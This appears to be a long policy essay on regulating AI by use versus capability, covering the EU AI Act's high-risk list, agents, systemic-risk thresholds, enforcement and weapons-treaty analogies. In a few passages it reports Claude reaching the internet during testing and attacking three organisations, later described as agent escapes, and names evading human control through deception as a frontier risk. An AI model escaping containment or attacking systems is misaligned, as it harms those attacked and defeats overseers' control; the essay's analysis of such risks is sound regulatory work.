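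Paragraph 12 gives chatbot companies a strong reason to choose the third course, since consistent exclusions cost far less than complying in eight areas at once. The rule would then mostly move the duties to whoever puts the chatbot to a listed use. This makes some sense, because the retailer decides to rank people. But the retailer probably knows very little about how the model works or what data went into it.

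### Who helps the new provider

Article 25 also shifts the provider's duties to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. Under the Omnibus's revised rules, the original provider must then cooperate closely with the new one, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing.

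The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Under paragraph 12, a chatbot company has to write something very similar to stay off the list. The same wording could therefore exempt the company from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer who takes them on.

The retailer may get some help from Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI system or model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. How this fits with the exception is unclear. A retailer with an ordinary subscription is also in a weak position to demand a special contract. The Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

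It is also unclear how much someone must do to change a system's intended purpose. A retailer that builds and names a screening tool has surely done so. A recruiter who pastes 30 CVs into a chat window and asks for a ranking may only have broken the terms of service. If that doesn't count, nobody has a provider's duties for the ranking, although the risk to the applicants is the same. Paragraph 14 of the draft, which summarises Article 25, does not settle this.

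The supervisor can also depend on who built the underlying model. Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would usually include a large developer's chatbot. The retailer built its screening tool on another firm's model, so a national authority would normally supervise it.

### Agents

AI agents raise a related problem, because a provider could split a listed use into steps that each look harmless. In a recruiting agent, one component might turn CVs into a table, another might score the rows, and a third might send invitations. Turning documents into structured data is a standard example of a narrow procedural task, so the provider could claim an exemption for the first component if it stood alone.

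Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would assess such a combination as a single system if the parts together materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft explicitly includes agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The whole recruiting agent would then be high-risk, including the part that only makes the table. Paragraph 76 still allows exemptions for procedural or preparatory functions that are separable and don't feed into the decision.

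Paragraph 90 appears to go further. It denies the exemptions to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, no component of an agent could use the filter once it matched a listed use, however small its role. But the paragraph refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, not agents, so the reference is probably a mistake for paragraph 75. If so, the narrower reading, which keeps the high-risk condition, is likely the intended one. This wording is worth checking in the final version.

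Both paragraphs still start from the provider's intended purpose. But an agent chooses many of its own steps, and may rank candidates when the user only asked it to "fill this vacancy". Whether that ranking is part of the agent's intended purpose depends again on paragraph 12, and on what the provider consistently excluded.

### What the list leaves out

None of the entries in Annex III covers offensive cyber work, help with biological weapons or automated AI research.

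The entry closest to covering cyberattacks is the one on critical infrastructure. It covers AI used to keep a power grid or a road network safe, so it guards against failures in the operator's own systems. It does not cover an outsider who uses AI to break into the grid's computers. The law enforcement entries cover AI used to assess suspects, victims and evidence.

The list has no area for scientific research, so no entry would cover a chatbot that explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The product route doesn't cover it either, because answering questions about biology doesn't by itself make a chatbot a medical device. In AI research, the employment entries cover software that hires or manages people, such as an agent that evaluates a machine-learning engineer's work, but not an agent that does the engineer's job.

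The Commission couldn't add most of these by delegated act, because they fall outside the eight areas. Legislators could add a ninth area, such as "breaking into other people's computer networks", but this would not achieve much under the present test, because no provider would declare that purpose. Paragraph 12 might still cover a general-purpose chatbot whose provider said nothing on the subject, but the provider could get it off the list by consistently prohibiting attacks. Criminals would ignore that prohibition, and the chatbot would be just as useful to them. When a provider excludes recruitment, the duties can at least pass to an identifiable employer.

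The duties are also poorly suited to preventing misuse. Accuracy and human oversight protect the people a system helps make decisions about. They do little to protect people from someone who uses the system as a weapon, and more accurate answers about pathogens would increase the danger. The duty to manage risks is more useful because it covers foreseeable misuse, but it applies only once the system is on the list.

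In 2026 the EU used a different trigger for a harmful use that no reputable provider would declare as its system's purpose. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits selling AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies, whatever the provider's documents say, if the system's capabilities or design make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

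A similar clause might work for some dangerous capabilities, but one would be harder to write for hacking, since defenders make the same requests as attackers. For the most capable models, the Act relies instead on separate rules for systemic-risk models.

### Delay and cost

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the product route. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force three days later. A European Parliament research note gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but according to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June.

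The European Union blames late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies in the regulation's preamble. The standards matter because the duties are general. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself, for example, how accurate a recruitment system needs to be.

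In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the high-risk standards. According to the European Parliament, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

The guidelines on classification were late too. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but even the draft came out more than three months after that date. Companies therefore spent the first half of 2026 preparing for an August deadline without official guidance on which systems it covered.

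It is unclear how far this counts against regulating uses. The missing standards concern the duties, and a capability-based rule with equally general duties would also need standards. The Act's own rules for general-purpose models started on time, in August 2025, but they rely on a code of practice, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. The trouble with national authorities is more closely connected to the list, because covering schools, banks, police forces and border posts in 27 countries takes many more supervisors than a rule for a small number of model developers.

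The most direct drawback of a list of uses is that it can be hard to tell which systems it covers. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in ordinary company functions. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be. The other 40% were unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

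The study used a draft of the Act, written before legislators had settled the four exemptions, and its sample of 106 systems can't represent all of European business. The Commission's many worked examples should have resolved some of the unclear cases. But the study also predates the widespread use of general-purpose chatbots in offices, and under paragraph 12, the classification of these chatbots depends on every advertisement and manual the provider issues.

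The postponement also affects which systems must comply, because a high-risk system already on the market before its new compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this to each type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool for years without meeting the duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

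Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Companies therefore shouldn't count on another extension.

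## The case for regulating models by capability

No provider will declare breaking into networks or helping with pathogens as its product's intended purpose, so a rule based on declared purpose never covers those uses. A rule triggered by capability can apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Supporters of such rules add that one model ends up in many products, that few companies can build the strongest models, and that nobody can take back a copy of a model once it has been released.

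*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early statement of this case. Howard was replying to it when he wrote that people would steal model weights or get them through bribery. Its 24 authors came from universities and research institutes, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models the proposed rules would cover. The paper defines "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Examples of these abilities include letting a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

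### Abilities that nobody planned

Developers mostly train a general-purpose model to predict the next piece of text, and its abilities come from that training rather than from developers choosing them one by one. Anderljung and colleagues report that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Several language models, for example, abruptly became able to unscramble words or answer questions in Persian once they were large enough.

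Some researchers dispute this and think the jumps come from how testers score the answers. The argument can hold even without the jumps, because a skill that grows steadily will still surprise a developer that never tested for it, and nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do.

Models also gain abilities after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step could improve its answers. Customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to a search engine. Flaws can also go unnoticed for years after release, as when a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction.

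Unplanned abilities make it even harder to list uses in advance. A single test before release will also miss whatever users find later, so the white paper recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments when important new information appears. This evidence is a stronger argument for continuing duties on the developer than for a one-off certificate.

### One model behind many products

Suppose a model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if the user phrases the request as a story. A legal drafting tool, a homework helper and a customer service bot built on that model may all have the same flaw. If the law regulated only uses, each product's maker would have to find and block the flaw separately. The model's developer could fix it once, at least for products that run the model on the developer's servers.

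The product makers usually know little about the model's training, so they are badly placed to do this work. Regulating by capability also makes supervision easier, because a single office can question the developers of the strongest models.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that a model can lack the context to tell whether a request is harmful, a point that Narayanan and Kapoor made central to their argument a year later. They also accept that users find ways around the refusals that developers train into models.

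But they take these as reasons for the developer to assess the model, restrict its release if necessary, and watch what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor want hosts to watch for misuse too. So the two sides disagree less about where to put defences than about whether a company should owe duties because its model is unusually capable.

### Few builders and many copies

Even in 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build. Using a finished model is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. Builders are also easier to find, and much easier to supervise than criminals and hostile governments. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a law article mostly critical of the EU's approach, cites a count of about 25 models above the EU's compute threshold, all from private companies.

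A developer can quickly lose control of a model once it shares the model with others. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They took their model offline over concerns about cost and safety, but left the code and documentation for replicating it public. In a slower case, about two years passed before a group reproduced and published the equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The white paper that collects these cases warns that they aren't necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial.

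Courts can punish someone who misuses a copied model, but no authority can retrieve the copies. Howard treats easy copying as a reason to give up on controlling models, while Anderljung and colleagues treat it as a reason to act before release. Both can be right, since copying weakens later controls and makes the decision to release more important.

An early control may not last long. According to the 2023 paper, others commonly matched a new result within one to two years, and Mint put the lag for China's top models at only months. A rule that binds only some countries' developers therefore mainly delays the spread of a capability, and its value depends on what defenders do during the delay.

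Newsom objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The white paper deliberately leaves out most narrow models. It cites a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. Somebody who builds a narrow model to find poisons knows what it is for, so a law can target that person's intent. This answers Newsom's objection when the builder has bad intentions, but does much less to address a legitimate laboratory's narrow model that somebody else copies.

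### How the argument changed by 2026

In 2023 this argument rested on forecasts. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities dangerous enough to meet their definition, but recommended that regulators assume the next generation could have them.

Supporters of regulating models by capability can now cite events such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic reported soon afterwards that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Neither incident involved a user to punish or an intended purpose to classify.

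Not all of the incidents show extraordinary ability. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's testing partner misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access, and that the attacks used fairly simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. A careful company could have prevented this with ordinary security. But a duty to contain such a model during testing has to apply to its developer, and rules that cover only customers' uses would not create that duty.

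### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies already sort their models by capability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber abilities. In September 2026, the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level and then limited access to the model's full cyber functions.

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the second of which concerns novel weapons. Applying these thresholds takes considerable judgement. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not crossed the second threshold.

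These policies are hard to reconcile with Riggle's claim that models have no capabilities to regulate. Companies may have some commercial interest in calling a product dangerously powerful, but they also accept restrictions on selling it. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides how to respond to the results. Thresholds set in law would let someone outside the company check its work.

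### How the EU added a second track

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law that sorted uses of AI into unacceptable, high and limited risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users by the end of 2023. Carey writes that products like it nearly derailed the Act because they fitted none of its categories. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

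France, Germany and Italy asked in November 2023 for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on models. The compromise that negotiators reached that December kept binding rules, in two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must supply some documentation, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must do much more.

Politics also shaped the line between the two groups, according to Ebers's *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, he reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below that line.

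### Which models count

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51*, covers a model that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of systems. It applies however the provider sells or publishes the model, so open-weight models count. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that a smaller variant of a large model also counts if the large one met the test.

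According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The law presumes high-impact capabilities once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the count includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning before deployment. If a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on the main run, 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and 2 × 10^24 on synthetic data, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies even though no single stage reached the threshold.

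The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3, released in 2025. The table compares these figures with the $3-billion-a-year developer's model from the earlier example and with the higher threshold in California's vetoed bill.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple of the EU's 10^25 | Multiple of California's 10^26 |
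|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Example developer's model | 2 × 10^26 | 20 | 2 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 4.6 |

Grok-3 used about 23 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out about two years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including some well behind the leaders. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when necessary, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the version of the Act in force from 27 July 2026. Lowering it to 10^24 would have covered considerably more models, since Carey counts 63 that had reached that level by December 2024.

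### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The requirement to notify on learning this matters for very large models. If Grok-3's training had run at a constant speed for 100 days, it would have passed 10^25 operations on the third day. A developer planning such a run would know this before training started, so it would have to notify the Commission early.

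The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities. A company training a model on GPT-4's scale today might show that the model is far less capable than the current leaders, but a promise to sell only to hospitals presumably wouldn't be enough. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

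The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption misses, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Annex XIII gives the criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduce between them:

- the number of parameters;
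- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

Carey objects that the annex doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria. The last two aren't capabilities, and would let the Commission designate a fairly ordinary model because many businesses depend on it. Designating models on that basis fits the argument about one model behind many products, but it means the EU's category is not based purely on capability.

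A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 contains no such procedure for models classified through notification.

### What the developer must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Ebers lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, monitoring and reporting serious incidents, taking corrective action, and keeping the model secure. Most of them resemble the safety standards in the 2023 white paper. The EU did not adopt the paper's more controversial suggestion of licences, so a developer has to notify the Commission but doesn't need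 its permission.

The Act's wording is too general to tell a developer what to test for. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to deal with the risk that a model contributes to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, escapes human control, aids cyberattacks, manipulates people or undermines their fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess the first four risks in every case. Carey criticises the drafters for moving fundamental rights to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and suspects that technical companies will favour whatever they can measure.

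The Code therefore covers much of what Annex III leaves out, and it also covers how the company is run. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Parliament points out that following it doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, though the Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool.

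### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

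Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model "in extreme cases". A withdrawal could work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. For a model with open weights, it would stop further official distribution but would not remove existing copies.

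The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. These gaps are a serious weakness in a regime that relies on developers to report incidents. But the Commission had a legal basis for its questions only because the Act covers models as well as uses.

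The AI Office has also begun looking at the automation of AI research. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the Office gave the Act's advisory forum a review covering this topic, along with capabilities and incidents.

In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. One legal difficulty is that the Act exempts some research, and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

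### The objection that this is not risk-based

Ebers argues that the systemic-risk category contradicts the rest of the Act. On his account, risk-based law regulates applications rather than the technology itself, and it matches duties to the probability and severity of harm. The Act defines risk as the combination of those two. But a general-purpose model has no particular application, so nobody knows which harm to estimate. The Act instead defines systemic risk by a model's effects on the EU market or on society as a whole, which Ebers thinks nobody can quantify.

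He also rejects the compute threshold, because danger also depends on context and training quality, and because smaller models can outperform larger ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, supported his research, which he describes as independent.

Carey also objects that the Act sorts AI systems into several tiers of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, but classifies a general-purpose model only as having systemic risk or not. A model twice over the threshold goes into the same category as one 46 times over. He thinks legislators used the term "systemic risk" because they didn't know what these models would do, and then let developers help define it through the Code.

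Recital 111 derives systemic risk from "particularly high capabilities" and treats compute as one approximation of them at the time. This reasoning is better than Ebers allows. A model that can help unskilled people break into networks makes such attacks more likely, and its presence in many products increases the possible damage. Capability therefore affects both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which together make up the Act's definition of risk, even if nobody can quantify either. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, doesn't quantify their risk either, and Ebers complains that legislators chose those uses with little evidence and as a political compromise. This part of his objection therefore applies to the whole Act.

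The law also gives the threshold a smaller role than its critics suggest. Carey writes that the threshold wrongly rules out systemic risk from models below 10^25, but Article 51 lets the Commission designate those models as posing systemic risk. If France and Germany did push the number up to protect their companies, the remedy would be to lower it or to designate the models it missed. Whether compute and tests track danger well enough for this purpose is a separate, empirical question.

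The Code's list of risks gives developers some of the guidance that Ebers, writing before the Code existed, found missing. Carey's worry about who wrote the guidance remains, as does his point about the gap between models and systems. Few rules beyond transparency duties apply to a chatbot built on a systemic-risk model unless it also falls under the high-risk list. Even so, Carey writes that general-purpose models' broad effects on society make it essential for the EU to regulate them.

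## Could a treaty control uses instead?

The EU's rules for the strongest models bind companies that sell in the EU, but not foreign armies or foreign laboratories that keep their models at home. A treaty could cover both. Its drafters would have good reason to base it on uses, because a schedule of capabilities would also control ordinary users. Weapons treaties have relied on rules about use and purpose since 1925. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done so with the most success, so it is the strongest precedent for an AI treaty of this kind.

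### The purpose test and the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Its Article II counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for purposes the convention does not prohibit, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against poisons, and law enforcement. Chemical-weapons lawyers call this rule the "general purpose criterion", but "purpose test" is less confusing because the rule has nothing to do with general-purpose AI.

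The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something to check. A laboratory may claim to keep a nerve agent for testing gas masks, which is a permitted purpose. If it holds 50 tonnes, far more than such testing requires, the stock is a chemical weapon regardless of the stated purpose.

Under Article II, the convention's three schedules list chemicals "for the application of verification measures", so they mainly determine which sites a government must declare and open to inspectors.

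| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Very little, mostly research and testing protective equipment | A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declaration above 1 tonne a year, inspection above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides, in very large amounts | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 tonnes |

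WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a student simulation of the UN, explains that any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was a chemical weapon even though it belonged to the Novichok family, which was on no schedule at the time. Member states later added the family to Schedule 1, with effect from 2020.

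Chlorine is a better guide to how a purpose test would work for AI. Cities use it to purify drinking water and factories use it to make plastics, so it is not on the schedules, and its producers make no routine declarations. UN and OPCW investigators found that Syrian government forces had dropped it on towns in 2014 and 2015. The purpose test made those attacks illegal, but routine inspections did nothing to prevent them. Investigators had to reconstruct the attacks afterwards from victims, samples and the remains of the containers.

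An AI treaty with a purpose test and no schedules would treat every model the way the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine. Governments can accept this for chlorine partly because it is a much less deadly weapon than sarin. Whether they could accept it for an AI model depends on how much damage the model's worst use could do before anyone responded.

The convention also bans one use outright. It allows the police to use tear gas but, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Information About the Convention* notes, prohibits riot control agents as a method of warfare. The gas and the canister can be identical in both cases. Enforcement again comes after the gas has been used. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected from a trench at the front, but did not say who had used it.

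### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, has a similar test. Under Article I (as reproduced by National Academies Press), states promise never to develop, make, store or obtain germs or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban is therefore not absolute, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*. For example, a vaccine maker can keep live anthrax.

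Article I separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. This design test works badly for equipment with several uses. Switzerland joined with a reservation that it would decide for itself which equipment counted, and the United States objected that no state should make that decision alone. On the American reading, an item counts if its design shows either that it could have no other use or that it was intended to be capable of the banned use. The Red Cross comments that few weapons or pieces of equipment would meet these criteria. A general-purpose AI model would not meet the first criterion, and the second requires proof of what its makers intended.

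The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

The Soviet Union was one of the original sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

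Inspectors might have caught a programme of that size. But the quantity part of the test is also weaker for living organisms, because bacteria multiply. A laboratory can lawfully hold a small vial, then grow a dangerous amount fairly quickly and destroy the surplus before inspectors arrive. Model weights are even harder to control this way, because copying them requires no growth medium and leaves no waste.

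### What lets inspectors check a purpose

Inspectors infer a chemist's purpose from physical facts, each of which has at best a partial equivalent for AI.

Quantity is the simplest evidence of a chemical's intended use. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a plant as a weapons factory if it makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no lawful use in the country in amounts above one tonne a year. It exempts plants whose capacity is below one tonne, and certain plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3% of the output. These rules work because an army needs far more poison than a research laboratory does.

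An inspector would learn almost nothing about how a model is used by counting copies, because a single copy can serve a student, a bank's security team and a thief. Models are also easy to copy. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

The closest thing to a measurable quantity is the computation used to run a model. Scale matters in an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents, according to Reuters reporting relayed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A treaty could require cloud companies to report unusually large users, but the amount of computation would reveal little about what those users were doing. A firm that runs 10,000 agents to test its own software uses about as much computation as one that runs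 10,000 agents to attack other people's software.

The convention's test also covers types, which is more promising. Someone could build a system that does nothing except write ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. A treaty could ban such a system, much as the chemical convention bans sarin almost entirely. But a general-purpose model might write ransomware on request, so criminals would have little need for the banned type.

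The comparison with the chemical convention holds up best for declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, its plans for destroying them, and any laboratories designed to develop them. Civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals also report. A chemical plant stays in one place and has a measurable capacity, which Article II bases on test runs or the plant's design.

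A large data centre is also hard to move, and the number and type of its chips determine its capacity. States could declare data centres without much technical difficulty. The declarations would show where somebody could train a very capable model or run one on a large scale. This would be useful for a rule based on training compute, but it wouldn't show what the computing is for. Declarations would also miss open-weight models run on machines too small to be worth declaring.

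Inspectors can then compare what went into a plant with what came out, which they call a material balance. Suppose an ink maker bought 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year, and its records show 90 tonnes in the ink it sold and 4 tonnes in storage. The company has to explain the other 6 tonnes. This is a powerful check, because a company that cheats has to falsify its purchases, sales or stock, and its suppliers' or customers' records may not match.

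Inspectors can't detect the theft of model weights by checking whether anything is missing, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Computation is a little easier to account for. An inspector could compare the hours that a data centre's chips ran with the jobs its owner reported, and a large secret training run might show up as a gap. This check would not reveal an attacker who pays for an ordinary account, because the owner would record those hours as normal customer service.

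Finally, inspectors visit and take samples, since chemical weapons leave residues that can last for years. They may also find shells or bombs designed to release the chemical, which are themselves banned and are good evidence of intent. Member states can request a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

An inspector who visits an AI company could test its model to learn what it can do. Evidence of purpose is more likely to be in the record of what users asked or in the system around the model, such as a standing instruction that names a target or a connected folder of stolen passwords. An intruder can delete a prompt in seconds, while a nerve agent's residue is harder to remove. A company that hosts a model can log what users do with it, but no company keeps those logs when users download a model and run it themselves.

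Negotiators could therefore write a purpose test for AI, and courts could apply it when they had good evidence. But the routine checks that make the chemical version credible mostly depend on properties that software doesn't have.

### When only use was illegal

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons. It was a reaction to the First World War, in which gas killed or injured around a million people. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The same was true of gas, so states could still lawfully research, make, buy and store both. Many states also reserved the right to use gas in retaliation for a gas attack, so in practice the protocol was closer to a promise not to use it first.

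Italy ratified the protocol in 1928. From December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia, which had also recently joined the protocol. The Italian government defended this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931. It used mustard gas against Iran from 1983 and nerve agents soon afterwards. UN experts confirmed the use of both in March 1984, but the Security Council took another two years to name Iraq as responsible and imposed no penalty. Iraq had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients for these weapons from Western companies. Those sales didn't breach the protocol, because it had no rules on trade or production.

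The Geneva Protocol had some value. In the Second World War, both Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of gas in Europe but did not use them in battle. Fear of retaliation probably explains this at least as well as the law does, since Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas against China, which had little to retaliate with. The protocol also gave the UN's experts a rule by which to judge Iraq's use of gas.

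Governments responded to the Geneva Protocol's failures by adding controls on the stages before use. In 1985, a year after the findings on Iraq, a group of countries began to coordinate export licences for the ingredients of chemical weapons. A 1972 convention banned possession of biological weapons, and a 1993 convention did the same for chemical weapons. The OPCW's members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in July 2023, almost a century after states had agreed not to use such weapons.

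For AI, the most relevant part of this history is that a state with a lawful stockpile could start using it almost at once, so the promise not to use it was only as strong as the expected punishment. The same would be true of a government that promised not to attack foreign power grids but kept models able to do so.

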